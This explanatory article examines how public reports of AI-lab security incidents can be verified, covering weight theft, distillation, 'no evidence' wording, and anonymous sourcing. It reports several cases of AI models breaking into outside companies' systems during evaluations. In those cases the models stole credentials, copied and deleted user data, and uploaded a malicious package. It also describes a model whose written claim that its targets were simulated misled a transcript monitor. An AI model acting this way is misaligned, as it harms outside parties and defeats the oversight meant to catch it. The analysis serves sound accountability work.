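# How public reports of security incidents at AI labs are verified, and what they can establish

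## What has to be shown before a leak or break-in counts as established

AI labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are companies that build large AI models. A security incident occurs when outsiders access a lab's systems, files, accounts or models without permission, or when a lapse makes such access possible. The term also covers a lab's own model accessing outside systems without permission. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for others, as Palmer (2026) reported in *OpenAI Claims Its AI Models Went Rogue and Hacked Another Company*.

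The public learns of leaks and break-ins from company statements, news reports, leaked files, researchers' write-ups, outside investigations and legal records. Few readers of these sources can inspect the systems concerned. A headline that a lab "was hacked" may be based on one password in a list of stolen passwords, or on a complete copy of a model on an outsider's disk. To tell such cases apart, readers need to know what material was involved and how much the evidence establishes.

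### What a lab has to lose

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up an AI model. Anyone with a full copy and the necessary hardware can run the model without its maker. Leading closed models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence on AI risk, and a thief avoids that cost. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting weights in the memory of the chips that run them, calls the marginal cost of reusing a copied model negligible. That is true relative to the cost of training, though the copy still needs chips to run on. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, points out that many of the safeguards that make a model refuse harmful requests are in the weights themselves, so a thief could remove them and pass the altered model on.

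*Securing AI Model Weights*, a study for which the American research organisation RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts, is a large part of why weight theft is often treated as the gravest case. It argues that weights are the product of the computing power, data and research that make a model expensive to develop. A rival would need all three to rebuild the weights, whereas a thief would need only the hardware to run the model and knowledge of its architecture (the layout of the network), which the weights themselves may reveal.

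RAND also counted one known case, "and arguably two", in which one of the best models of its time leaked irreversibly, pointing to a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025. Both counts can be right, because a model can leak without a break-in. Meta had been giving its model to approved researchers, and a copy got from that group onto the open internet.

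Source code is the software used to train a model, serve it to customers and build products on it. Research secrets are harder to define. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends the earlier RAND study to "algorithmic insights", the methods and know-how that make models better or cheaper. Such methods are worth a lot, because between 2012 and 2023 the computing power a language model needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. Someone who steals a method has no model to run, and may be unable to do much with it without chips, data and engineers. But a well-equipped thief can apply it to every model they build afterwards, so Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider some insights more strategically valuable than any single model.

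The loss of a research secret is hard to verify partly because the secret can be so small. A method may fit into a few sentences and exist at once in code, in internal documents and in several people's heads. Someone can pass it on in a conversation that no computer records. SecurityWeek's *Employee Arrested After Listening Device Found in OpenAI Conference Room* (2026) reports that US authorities charged an OpenAI engineer in October 2026 with secretly installing a recording device in a conference room.

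User and business data include customers' names, payment details and conversations with a chatbot, along with the lab's own contracts, plans and email. When this data leaks, much of the harm falls on people outside the lab. Unlike a payment card, which a user can replace, a leaked conversation about an illness or a divorce cannot be made private again.

Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens that let their holder into an account or system. They matter because they may open any of the other assets. Their owner can make them worthless by changing them, but only if the owner knows which ones got out. International Business Times reported in *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026) that during the July 2026 incident OpenAI's models also gained access to hundreds of stored secrets in the company's own systems. That number doesn't show what each secret gave access to or whether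 anyone tried to use it.

### Using a model through a login

Most people who use a leading model never have it on their own machine. They type a request into an app, or their software sends one through an API (an interface that lets one program call another). The model runs on the lab's computers and sends back an answer. The lab can record the exchange, filter it, close the account or change the model overnight. Some labs also let customers adjust a model for their own purposes while keeping it on the lab's machines. Once someone has downloaded the weights, the lab loses these controls over the downloaded copies. It can't see how they behave, and it has no way to recall them.

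"Outsiders gained access to the model" can mean either that they could send it requests or that they have a copy of its weights. The lab can block requests within minutes, leaving the outsiders with only the answers they already received, but it can't revoke access to weights they already hold.

Public argument about distillation confuses it with a break-in. Distillation, in this dispute, means sending thousands or millions of questions to a strong model and training a cheaper one on the replies. As The Next Web explains, this takes neither stolen weights nor a break-in to anyone's servers. In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, issued a memo accusing foreign entities, mainly in China, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Defense One (2026) reported that Kratsios spoke of tens of thousands of proxies and of jailbreaking,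 which means getting around a model's restrictions. The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) described this as foreign entities "cracking into" American networks to extract the models.

The language of theft has spread well beyond one newspaper. A bill before Congress is called the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, and it would require assessments of "model extraction attacks", according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. In September, three US security agencies issued a joint advisory on the same practice. Defense One covered it in *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026), which uses the word "steal" in its headline but describes Chinese companies querying American models.

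Distillation can still be harmful, and opening accounts under false names to get round a lab's rules is a security incident because it uses the lab's system without permission. But distillation takes only a model's answers, and Kratsios himself said the resulting models cannot match the full capabilities of the originals. An accusation of distillation does not include a claim that anyone in China has an American model's weights.

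### Five claims that reports run together

A full account of an incident includes up to five separate claims. Exposure means that outsiders could have reached the material, whether or not anyone did. Access means that someone reached it or used the system. Exfiltration means that someone took a copy out of the owner's systems. Later use means that someone did something with the copy. Attribution is a finding about who was responsible.

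Suppose someone on a criminal forum is selling a file of stolen logins that includes the work password of an engineer at an AI lab.

To establish exposure, someone has to show that the password worked, because files of this kind contain many old entries. The lab can check the password against its own systems, along with when the engineer last changed it and whether the account also requires a code from the engineer's phone. If a code is required, the password alone may not be enough to log in. A reporter who has obtained the file cannot lawfully try the login, so they can report only that the entry exists.

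Showing that someone gained access requires evidence that they got in. The lab's logs, which are records of logins, requests and data transfers, might show a successful login at three in the morning from a country the engineer had not visited before. This suggests an intrusion, but engineers travel, and many use services that make their traffic appear to come from somewhere else. The lab therefore has to ask the engineer and compare the device with the usual one. Even a confirmed intrusion establishes access only to what the intruder opened. The account may have had permission to open a hundred times as much, and it is easy to report the larger figure as the loss.

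To check for exfiltration, the lab would look at download records and the volume of traffic leaving its network. Suppose 300 megabytes left the network during the suspicious session. According to RAND, frontier models already needed terabytes of storage in 2024. Since 300 megabytes is 0.03 per cent of one terabyte, that transfer could not have contained a full copy of such a model. It could still have contained a great deal of source code, and a list of keys would need far less space. An intruder can also photograph the screen, which leaves no transfer to find.

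Evidence that stolen material has been used tends to surface outside the lab. For example, someone uses a stolen key to run up charges on a cloud account, or a customer receives a fraudulent message that quotes a private conversation. Such evidence can prove exfiltration if the material existed nowhere else, but it proves much less if a supplier held the same data, because the copy may have come from the supplier. It is less clear whether outsiders can recognise stolen weights by testing a suspect model.

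Attribution is the weakest point of the invented case because the password was for sale and anybody could have bought it. The network address in the logs may belong to a rented server. The person who stole the password, the one who sold it and the one who logged in may never have met. Investigators would want the payment records for that server, tools or habits that match those from earlier break-ins, or a seized computer with the lab's files on it.

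Proof of exfiltration is also proof of access, even when nobody knows how the intruder got in. But proof of access does not establish exfiltration, and the existence of a way in is not evidence that anyone used it. Attribution can come at any stage, or never. Palmer reported that Hugging Face disclosed its breach before OpenAI said that its own models were responsible. Readers of the first announcement could be confident that a break-in had happened without knowing who or what had done it.

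### Who holds the evidence

Nearly all the records in the invented case belong to the lab, and its suppliers hold most of the rest. Labs often run their models on rented chips in shared data centres, as *CloakLM* notes, so the machine a thief would copy the weights from may belong to another company. Other firms handle logins or payments. Each of these companies can confirm or contradict what the lab says. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's rogue agent breached a second company, executive confirms* that the chief technology officer of Modal Labs, a cloud company, had confirmed that an OpenAI agent compromised an account there. In 2024, according to Just Security, security researchers at Microsoft observed people allegedly affiliated with the Chinese lab DeepSeek drawing large volumes of data through OpenAI's API. Just Security calls this "exfiltrating", although the route was the model's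 ordinary interface.

Some patterns are visible only to a party that can see every account. Anthropic said in February 2026 that Chinese labs had generated 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, figures that Lawfare rightly attributes to the company. That is roughly 670 exchanges per account, which a busy, honest customer could match. The campaign becomes visible only when the accounts are linked, and outsiders can't check those links without Anthropic's records.

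An intruder who has copies of the stolen data can show exfiltration directly, but also chooses which samples to show. Reporters and the public usually have neither the copies nor the victim's logs, and the public normally gets only the conclusion drawn from those records. Victims have legitimate reasons to keep their records private. Hugging Face ran its forensic analysis on its own infrastructure, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) lists as one benefit that no attacker data or credentials left the company's environment. Publishing the raw logs would have lost that benefit.

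Estimates of how well labs defend themselves can make a reported theft more or less believable, but they are not evidence that it took place. The state of the labs' defences is not public either, so outsiders have tried to place the labs on the scale of five security levels set out in RAND's 2024 study. The speaker in *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, guessed that most were finishing level 2 and moving into level 3. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 commentary, puts them at roughly level 3, enough to disrupt criminal gangs and disloyal employees but not attackers with greater resources. If these estimates are about right, it is believable that a foreign state could carry out a successful operation, and that it could do so without anyone ever noticing.

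### Reasons to overstate and understate

A lab may understate a break-in to keep customers, calm investors and avoid lawsuits, and it can do so with wording that is true but narrow, such as "no evidence". It can also have less obvious reasons to exaggerate. Calling the attacker highly sophisticated excuses the lab's defences, and an alarming story about what a model did on its own advertises the model's capabilities. After OpenAI announced the July incident, Combs (2026) raised both possibilities in *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*; the FBI declined to comment. In the distillation dispute, the labs that supply the numbers have a commercial interest because the cheaper models undercut their prices.

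Intruders who want a ransom, a buyer or a reputation benefit from exaggerating what they took, while those who still have access or fear prosecution benefit from staying quiet. Security researchers build careers and sell services on dramatic findings, but they also have a legal reason to stop early and claim little, since testing further than necessary could be an offence. A supplier and its customer would each like the other to be at fault. Reporters want to publish first, and they depend on sources who have their own interests.

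Governments that make accusations have policies to advance and intelligence methods to protect. Kratsios's memo appeared three weeks before a planned meeting between the American and Chinese presidents, and The Next Web described it as presenting AI protection partly as a bargaining chip. The joint advisory that followed in September alleged that Chinese companies had routed millions of requests to American models across different accounts and platforms, CyberScoop reported. The agencies that issued it seldom publish the intelligence behind such findings. The accused have an even plainer motive to deny the accusations. The Chinese Embassy in Washington had denied the earlier ones in a statement, quoted by TechRadar, that said Beijing attaches importance to intellectual property but did not address any particular account or request.

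A motive to exaggerate does not make a claim false, and discounting every interested party would leave no sources. It is more useful to ask how much a statement harms the person or company making it. OpenAI's admission that its models had broken into another company was damaging, but it also showed how skilled the models were. The confirmation from Modal Labs is stronger evidence, because a cloud company gains very little by telling its customers that an intruder got into an account on its platform.

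## Company statements and the meaning of "no evidence"

A company's damaging admission about itself is strong evidence. Anthropic made one on 30 July 2026, when it announced in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that its Claude models had broken into the real systems of three outside organisations during tests of the models' hacking skills. By then it had reached two of the three, and neither had noticed anything. Anthropic could probably have kept quiet without anyone finding out. The announcement also had little promotional value, since the models had used only basic techniques.

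An admission is more credible only for the part that damages the company. Anthropic's announcement also included an explanation that helped the company. Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, the effort to make a model behave as its makers intend, and distinguished them from the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI had admitted nine days earlier. Six weeks later, Anthropic withdrew the explanation. The number of incidents a company admits is also best treated as a minimum, since Anthropic's count rose from three to four.

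### Kinds of negative statement

Companies also tell the public what did not happen, and small differences in the wording of these statements matter a great deal. "The data was not accessed", "we found no evidence of access" and "there is no indication so far" may reassure a customer equally, but they are claims about different things.

"The data was not accessed" is a claim about the event itself. To justify it, a company needs either records complete enough to show any access or a reason why access was impossible. Anthropic gave such a reason in July for its own secrets, saying that the tests ran on dedicated machines with no access to its sensitive internal systems or customer data. Readers can't inspect those machines, but an investigator could. A flat denial is therefore some evidence, because the company would have no excuse if it proved wrong.

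A company can truthfully say "We found no evidence of access" whether it spent a month reviewing complete logs or kept no logs at all, because the statement describes only what its search found. The phrase isn't necessarily evasive, since an honest investigator with imperfect records often can't say more. "No indication so far" commits the company to even less, because the search may have barely begun, and the company may mean only that no customer has complained.

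METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, expressed different degrees of confidence in its August security update (METR, 2026). In March, attackers had stolen one of its keys and spent a substantial amount of its credits on public AI models. In May, attackers probed its public systems and tried and failed to reach internal data. After investigating with its security consultants, METR wrote that "we believe no sensitive information was accessed". It reported only an "initial scan" for whether AI agents had hacked anyone during its own tests, and wrote that it "currently" had no evidence that they had. The wording suggests that the first conclusion is better supported, but readers still have to take METR's word for what counts as sensitive.

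### How much an empty search lowers the risk

The value of "we found no evidence" depends on how likely the search was to find a theft if there had been one. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that intruders steal something in 5 per cent of incidents of a certain kind, or 500 out of 10,000. Suppose also that the search never raises a false alarm, so it finds nothing in the other 9,500.

If the search catches 95 per cent of thefts, it misses 25. Companies then report "no evidence" in 9,525 incidents, about 0.3 per cent of which were thefts. If the search catches 60 per cent, it misses 200, and the chance of theft after a report of "no evidence" is about 2 per cent. If it catches only 10 per cent, it misses 450, and the chance is still about 4.5 per cent. In general, if the chance of theft before the search is p and the search catches a share s of thefts, the chance after a search that finds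 nothing is p(1 − s) ÷ (p(1 − s) + 1 − p).

| Share of thefts the search catches | Chance of theft after an empty search, starting from 5% | Starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.3% | 5% |
| 60% | 2% | 29% |
| 10% | 4.5% | 47% |

The company can publish the same sentence, "we found no evidence", in every row of the table. A search that catches one theft in ten is hardly better than no search, but a reader who sees only that sentence cannot tell such a search from a good one.

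The last column applies when there is already some reason to suspect a theft, such as a stranger offering plausible samples for sale. Even if a very good search finds nothing, the chance of a theft is still 5 per cent, the same as in the other column before any search. So a "no evidence" statement that should settle a routine scare may be inadequate once samples are circulating.

### What readers need to know about the search

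Companies rarely publish the share of thefts that their search would have caught, and often they can't know it. Readers can form a rough idea if they know which logs existed, how long the company kept them, which of them it searched and who did the checking. Evidence of a theft can be lost or missed at each of these points, so a search can miss many thefts even when every step is fairly reliable. Suppose a theft has a 90 per cent chance of leaving a log entry, the entry has a 90 per cent chance of still being there, the search has a 90 per cent chance of covering it, and the reviewer has a 90 per cent chance of recognising and reporting it. Together, these steps would catch only about 66 per cent of thefts.

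Logs can be missing by accident. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a case from an Anthropic risk report. From May 2025 to April 2026, a setting meant for internal use switched off the company's filters on traffic from the platforms where contractors talk to its models and rate them. It also switched off the logging, so flagged traffic never reached a reviewer. This was not a break-in, but anyone who checked the usual review records during those months could truthfully have said they found nothing, because the evidence was only in the raw transcripts, which nobody had a reason to read.

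How long a company keeps its logs matters because it may discover an intrusion long after it happens. Anthropic's fourth incident took place in January and was discovered in August. A company that deleted its logs after 90 days would no longer have had the January logs by then, and it could have published "no evidence" in good faith.

Reviews described as "independent" are done under very different arrangements. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) report that they worked solely from Anthropic's internal version of the report and that Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Reviewers working on those terms can check whether the company's conclusions follow from its document, but not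 whether the document leaves something out, which is usually what outsiders most want to know about a security incident.

### Anthropic's search of its own tests

The tests in Anthropic's July announcement were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. They should have had no connection to the internet. After OpenAI's admission on 21 July, Anthropic began searching its own records for similar break-ins on 23 July, and stopped all its cyber evaluations that day. It reviewed 141,006 runs (each a single attempt at an exercise) in which Claude could have reached the internet, and by the next day it had found three incidents. On 27 July it notified the three organisations, or tried to, along with Irregular, the company whose test environment it had used. It published the announcement on 30 July.

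A week from start to publication is fast, but the incidents had gone unnoticed for much longer, the earliest since April, partly because there was little monitoring. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, Anthropic acknowledged that it had monitored some high-risk evaluations but had generally waited until tests were over and then run automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts, the step-by-step records of what a model wrote and did.

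Sampling works badly for events this rare. The three incidents involved six runs, or about one in 23,500, and four of the six were against the same organisation. If Anthropic had been checking one transcript in a hundred (an invented figure), its sample would have had about a 6 per cent chance of including any of the six, so it could have gone on finding no evidence for a long time.

The July review also missed an incident. On 9 September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* reported a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into an outside party's machine in January 2026, collected further credentials there and read one person's personal information. Anthropic discovered this about seven months later.

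Anthropic said it missed this because it had relied on an AI agent to search the transcripts, as there were so many and it wanted to disclose quickly. The agent overlooked a whole set of transcripts that also had internet access. The 141,006 runs were only those the search had found, though a reader in July could fairly have taken them for all the runs in which Claude might have reached the internet. A precise count of the records a company examined is reassuring, but the number of relevant records it didn't examine matters more, and the company may not know that number.

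SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic found the missing transcripts while compiling files for METR, which had agreed to look into the incidents. It found them only because METR had asked for material, so the outside review improved the search before METR published anything.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, roughly 3,400 times as many as in July. The transcripts included many tests unrelated to hacking, as well as model training records. A first pass flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2 per cent, for signs of internet access such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others "of similar or worse severity".

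This is a much better negative statement than the one readers could have drawn from the July announcement, because it includes the size of the search, its method and a test of whether it works. But the test is weak. A search that catches only 60 per cent of such incidents would find all four about 13 per cent of the time. Anthropic had also already found these four incidents, so they may well be easier to find than others.

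The reviewer may also miss incidents. Anthropic tested a separate monitoring system, which uses a Claude model to read transcripts, on the incident involving a model called Claude Mythos 5. The system flagged only around 1 per cent of that model's actions. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that its targets were simulated, and the monitor treated this as true. When the researchers showed the monitor only the actions and their results, without the written reasoning, it flagged about half. Anthropic did not use this system to search the 481 million transcripts, but that search also relied on Claude to interpret what Claude had done.

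The phrase "of similar or worse severity" allows for milder cases, but news reports can easily omit the phrase. Muncaster (2026), in *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*, reported without that qualification that the company had found no additional cases beyond the four, while SecurityWeek included it.

### What changed between July and September

In July, Anthropic reported that one model, Claude Opus 4.7, had extracted credentials from a company and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. In September, it added that the model had downloaded users' email addresses, pulled their chat histories and deleted a user's account. Nothing in the July report was false, but its readers would not have guessed that the model had also copied and deleted data.

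According to Xinhua's *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026), Anthropic had found no evidence that the incidents led to the theft or exposure of sensitive information. Anthropic's July post does not include this statement, and it reports stolen credentials. A statement of "no evidence" that appears only in a news summary is therefore worth checking against the company's own text.

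Anthropic also withdrew its explanation for the models' actions. In July it said that Claude attacked real systems because it believed they were part of the exercise, and called this belief arguably reasonable. In September it concluded that the models had leaned towards that interpretation despite considerable evidence against it. It acknowledged that it shouldn't have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude had written.

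The September report also cast doubt on one of the more reassuring details in the July announcement. An unreleased research model had stopped its attack after identifying its target as real, and Anthropic had presented this as a hopeful sign about newer models. For the September report, researchers restarted the model many times from just before that point, and it stopped the attack within ten actions in only 5.5 per cent of the reruns. Anthropic now thinks the original stop may have been luck.

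On 10 September Anthropic corrected two details in the new report that had overstated the harm. A malicious software package that Mythos 5 had uploaded to a public library was online for less than an hour, not about 90 minutes. The research model had tried to get into several neighbouring systems but got into only one. These mistakes look more like haste than spin, and they make it easier to believe that the omissions in July were honest.

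By the end of August, Anthropic had changed how it monitors such tests. An automated monitor now follows them as they run, blocks escape attempts and unexpected internet connections, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also asked outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to verify the isolation before every test, state in the instructions what is off limits and monitor continuously. If these measures work as described, a future "we found no evidence" from Anthropic will deserve more weight, because there will be a record from the time and someone will have been looking at it. In the post describing the measures, Anthropic still counted three incidents, although it found the missed transcripts at some point in August.

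METR's investigation has much better terms than the review by Jurkovic and colleagues. Under its agreement with Anthropic, METR can read transcripts from outside the incident period and question employees, who may share confidential information. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks, and both sides can extend it. METR appears not to have published its findings by early December 2026, so the count of four still depends on Anthropic's own searches.

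### OpenAI's notice about Mixpanel

A company can be far more definite about what a particular file contained. On 26 November 2025 OpenAI published *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident*. An intruder had exported a set of data from Mixpanel, a supplier that recorded how visitors used the website where developers manage their OpenAI accounts.

OpenAI said the data might include names, email addresses, approximate location, browser and operating system, the website a visitor had come from, and user or organisation IDs. It denied outright that the incident had exposed chats, passwords, API keys, payment details or government IDs.

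These denials deserve a good deal of trust because OpenAI could check them easily. Mixpanel had given it the affected dataset on 25 November, and searching a file for passwords is much simpler than searching a network for an intruder. But OpenAI could not tell from the file alone whether Mixpanel had identified everything the intruder took, because that check depended on Mixpanel's logs.

OpenAI changed its wording when it discussed possible effects on systems or data outside Mixpanel, writing that it had "found no evidence" of them and was still monitoring for misuse. This shift from a flat denial to "no evidence" within a single notice is useful to readers because it marks where the company could no longer check for itself.

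The list of fields has held up, but OpenAI's first description of the people affected was incomplete. It referred only to API users, and MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI API Users Hit With Third-Party Security Breach* reported that ChatGPT users were not affected. On 19 December OpenAI added that the breach had also affected a "limited number" of ChatGPT users who had sent requests to its help centre or logged in to the developers' website. OpenAI maintains that it had identified and notified all of them in its original round of messages. If so, it knew in November whose data was in the file but described the group too narrowly in public. It gave no figure for either group, so it is unclear how many people "limited" refers to.

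### Reasons for publishing early and leaving things out

Companies give several reasons for making incomplete statements, and most are good reasons to leave something out. But a reason may not fit the particular fact that the company withheld, or it may no longer apply.

Anthropic blamed speed both for the gap in its July search and for its overconfident account of the models' beliefs. Moving quickly did help two organisations learn of break-ins they had missed, and it gave other labs a reason to search their own records. But Anthropic had contacted the two organisations before it went public, so their safety did not depend on when the post came out. Haste is a fair excuse for an incomplete count but a poor one for a confident explanation, since leaving the explanation out would have been even quicker. Anthropic was honest in warning in July that the post reflected its current understanding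 and might change, but a warning beside each doubtful claim would have been more useful to readers than one for the whole post.

A live investigation can also justify silence, since intruders who learn what the victim knows may delete their traces or move elsewhere. This applied to some extent to Mixpanel, which was dealing with an unknown human attacker. Jungco (2025), in *OpenAI Confirms Data Exposure After Mixpanel Breach*, reported that Mixpanel traced the breach to a fraudulent text message and said it had more than 11,000 corporate customers, so it may have had a lot of data to review. But Mixpanel discovered the intruder on 9 November and took 16 days to give OpenAI the file. During that time, people whose names and email addresses had been stolen had no particular reason to be suspicious of messages that appeared to come from OpenAI. The argument hardly applies to Anthropic, because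 the intruder was its own model and the runs had ended.

Publishing the details of an unpatched flaw may help attackers, so there is good reason to withhold them, and often the victim's name, until the flaw is fixed. On 30 July Anthropic had still not reached one of the three organisations, and anyone who knew where to look may have been able to exploit its weaknesses. The same concern doesn't justify withholding dates, the kinds of data involved or the number of people affected, because none of these helps an attacker get in.

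Anthropic declined to release most of the transcripts, citing the protection of victims. This is reasonable, since the transcripts show how to get into real companies and contain real people's data. Anthropic did release the transcript of the Mythos 5 incident. But privacy can't explain why the July announcement left out the deleted account and the chat histories, because Anthropic mentioned both in September, still without naming the company, and exposed nobody. Either its staff hadn't noticed these details by July or they judged them not worth mentioning, and the public record doesn't show which.

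Companies also have no agreed rule about which incidents call for a statement. In early September, Nightingale Collective reported that AI agents had left about 18,000 posts on a little-known German wiki to share answers during a research task. OpenAI confirmed that the agents were its own. According to Muncaster, OpenAI added that AI developers still lacked a clear standard for reporting such misbehaviour, and that it was working on one. Until such a standard exists, readers can't take a lab's silence to mean that it looked and found nothing. The lab may not have looked, or may have found something and decided that it didn't call for a statement.

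## News reports based on anonymous sources, documents and demonstrations

When a lab does not disclose an incident, the public may still learn of it from a reporter. Early in 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details about the design of its technology. OpenAI told its staff that April. Outsiders learned the details of the breach only in July 2024, when the New York Times first reported them, relying on two people it did not name. The Star also ran the story, as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024).

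Reporters cannot force a lab to hand over its logs, but they can talk to people who know about the incident, read documents, watch someone use the system, ask outside experts for an opinion and ask the company to respond to the claim.

### How reporters check a claimed break-in

Many large newsrooms have written rules on unnamed sources, and those of the Associated Press (AP), a news agency, are fairly strict. According to AP's *When is it OK to use anonymous sources*, the source must have direct knowledge, the information must be fact, not opinion, and the reporter must have no other way to get it. A manager must approve its use. AP also routinely asks for more than one independent source.

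The New York Times requires an editor to know who an anonymous source is before publication, according to the journalism institute Poynter (2016). This guards against invented sources. A journalism course at New York University recalls coverage of the Washington-area sniper case that relied on unnamed law enforcement sources who turned out not to exist. But nobody can independently check whether the Times follows its rule, as Okrent (2004) pointed out in *Daniel Okrent’s 2004 New York Times Column Even More Relevant Today* when he was the paper's public editor, an in-house critic who wrote on behalf of readers.

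A second source helps confirm an incident only if that person learned about it separately. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that sources of a certain kind are wrong one time in ten. Two of them with separate knowledge will both be wrong only one time in a hundred. But if both heard about a break-in from executives at the same staff meeting, the chance of error stays at one in ten. Their agreement is good evidence of what the executives said, but it adds nothing about what the intruder did. A security engineer who had read the logs would be a much better second source.

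Readers often can't tell which kind of source a report relies on, because "a person familiar with the matter" could be either. The Ethics and Journalism Initiative's *Best Practices* advises reporters to negotiate with the source for a fuller description, for instance that the person read the minutes of the board meeting in question. Gawker's *New York Times Warns Newsroom on Anonymous Sources* reproduces a memo in which the *Times*'s standards editor raises questions about motive, including whether the company fired the source. That question is worth asking about anyone who talks about an AI lab.

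Documents record what somebody wrote at the time, including dates and numbers that a source might misremember. But a genuine document can still be wrong. For example, an incident report from the first day may list systems that the intruder turned out not to have touched. The source also decides which documents the reporter sees. AP therefore wants its reporters to explain, as far as they can, how they obtained any leaked documents that a story depends on. Screenshots need particular caution because anyone can alter one in minutes.

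A live demonstration is harder to fake than a document, especially if the reporter chooses what to type. It can also show that someone has access now, whereas a document can only show that they had access when it was created.

Outside experts can say whether a claimed method would work and whether a sample looks authentic. Unless they have examined the evidence themselves, they are judging only how plausible the story is, which doesn't establish that it is true.

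The company's reply could add more than anonymous sources, documents or demonstrations, because the company has the logs. Asking for a reply also lets the company correct simple errors and point out details that would help other attackers. But a company that first hears of a problem from a reporter may have had only hours to look into it, and can often say only that it is investigating. A refusal to comment is very weak evidence, because companies decline to comment on both true and false stories.

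### The 2023 intrusion at OpenAI

According to the Times's two sources, the hacker took details from an online forum where employees discussed OpenAI's latest technologies, but did not reach the systems that OpenAI uses to build and store its models. If that is right, the hacker did not get the model weights.

The loss could still have been serious, because a forum where researchers discuss their newest work is likely to contain valuable research secrets. The story does not specify the stolen details, which could have been anything from general remarks about a design to instructions a competitor could follow.

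Executives told employees about the intrusion at an all-hands meeting in San Francisco in April 2023. They also informed the board, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's copy of the Times story, *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024). The two sources said the executives chose not to tell the public because the hacker had stolen no information about customers or partners. The executives also saw no threat to national security, since they took the hacker for a private person who had "no known ties" to any foreign state. OpenAI did not inform the FBI or other law enforcement.

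The reason for not telling the public makes some sense if an announcement is meant to warn people who may be harmed, since customers can't do anything about a stolen research discussion. But some employees worried that foreign adversaries such as China could steal AI technology, and the safety of customer data is irrelevant to that worry.

OpenAI's judgement about national security depended on who it thought the hacker was, and the public doesn't know how it reached that view. The value of "no known ties" depends on how hard OpenAI looked for them. Investigators with legal powers could have looked harder, for example by getting a court order for an internet company's customer records. OpenAI may well have been right that the hacker was a private individual, but by not telling the FBI it gave up one of the best ways to find out.

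The executives had told employees about the intrusion at a company-wide meeting, so many people could truthfully call themselves familiar with the incident. The Times's two sources may have investigated it or may only have attended the meeting. Either way, the story is strong evidence that an intrusion took place, since executives have little reason to invent one for their own staff. It is weaker evidence that the hacker never reached the systems where OpenAI builds its models, because both sources may have been repeating what the executives believed. The story also leaves out whether the sources still worked at OpenAI and whether they were among the employees alarmed by the intrusion.

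One critic, Leopold Aschenbrenner, spoke under his own name. He had worked at OpenAI on ensuring that future AI would not cause serious harm. After the breach, he sent the board a memo arguing that the company was not doing enough to stop the Chinese government and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI dismissed him in the spring of 2024. He said the company fired him for leaking other information, and he argued that the dismissal was politically motivated. He had alluded to the breach on a podcast shortly before the Times published its story. Liz Bourgeois, an OpenAI spokesperson, said the company appreciated the concerns he had raised but that they "did not lead to his separation". She also said OpenAI disagreed with many of his later claims about its work.

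OpenAI and Aschenbrenner each have an interest in their own version of his dismissal, and the evidence that could settle the dispute is in OpenAI's internal records. But the evidence for the intrusion does not depend on which version is true. The Times attributed the main facts to its two unnamed sources and not to Aschenbrenner, whose grievance would have made him a poor sole witness. OpenAI would also have had a strong reason to deny a false story about a hack, and Bourgeois did not deny that the intrusion had happened. The Times had an interest too, because it was suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and it disclosed the lawsuit in the story.

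### The demonstration of Claude Mythos Preview

On 21 April 2026, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using Claude Mythos Preview without permission. Anthropic considered the model too dangerous for general release because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Earlier that month, it had announced that it would offer the model to a limited number of companies so that they could secure their own systems. Bloomberg had only one source for the story, but that source could show the reporters evidence. The source said that the group had gained access on the day of Anthropic's announcement and had used the model regularly since.

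Bloomberg withheld the person's name because the person feared reprisal. SiliconANGLE (2026) noted that Bloomberg had viewed documentation and that the person had supported the account with screenshots and a live demonstration. Slashdot, a technology news site, reproduced later paragraphs of the report under the same headline. According to those paragraphs, the person had done contract work evaluating Anthropic's models and had permission to use some of them for that work.

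So the source had taken part in the events and had direct knowledge of them. According to an old memo to Bloomberg's journalists in Gawker's *Bloomberg Boss Lectures Businessweek Newbies*, the people taking part in the action are the most accurate sources. These people may also have the most to hide.

A live demonstration to a reporter shows that someone can use Mythos, provided the model answering their requests really is Mythos. A name on the screen is weak evidence of that, and so is the model's own answer when asked what it is, because whoever sets up a model can instruct it to give any name. An account record from the real service would be stronger evidence, as would seeing the model complete a task that no publicly available model can do. Anthropic's decision to investigate makes a hoax less likely but doesn't confirm the story.

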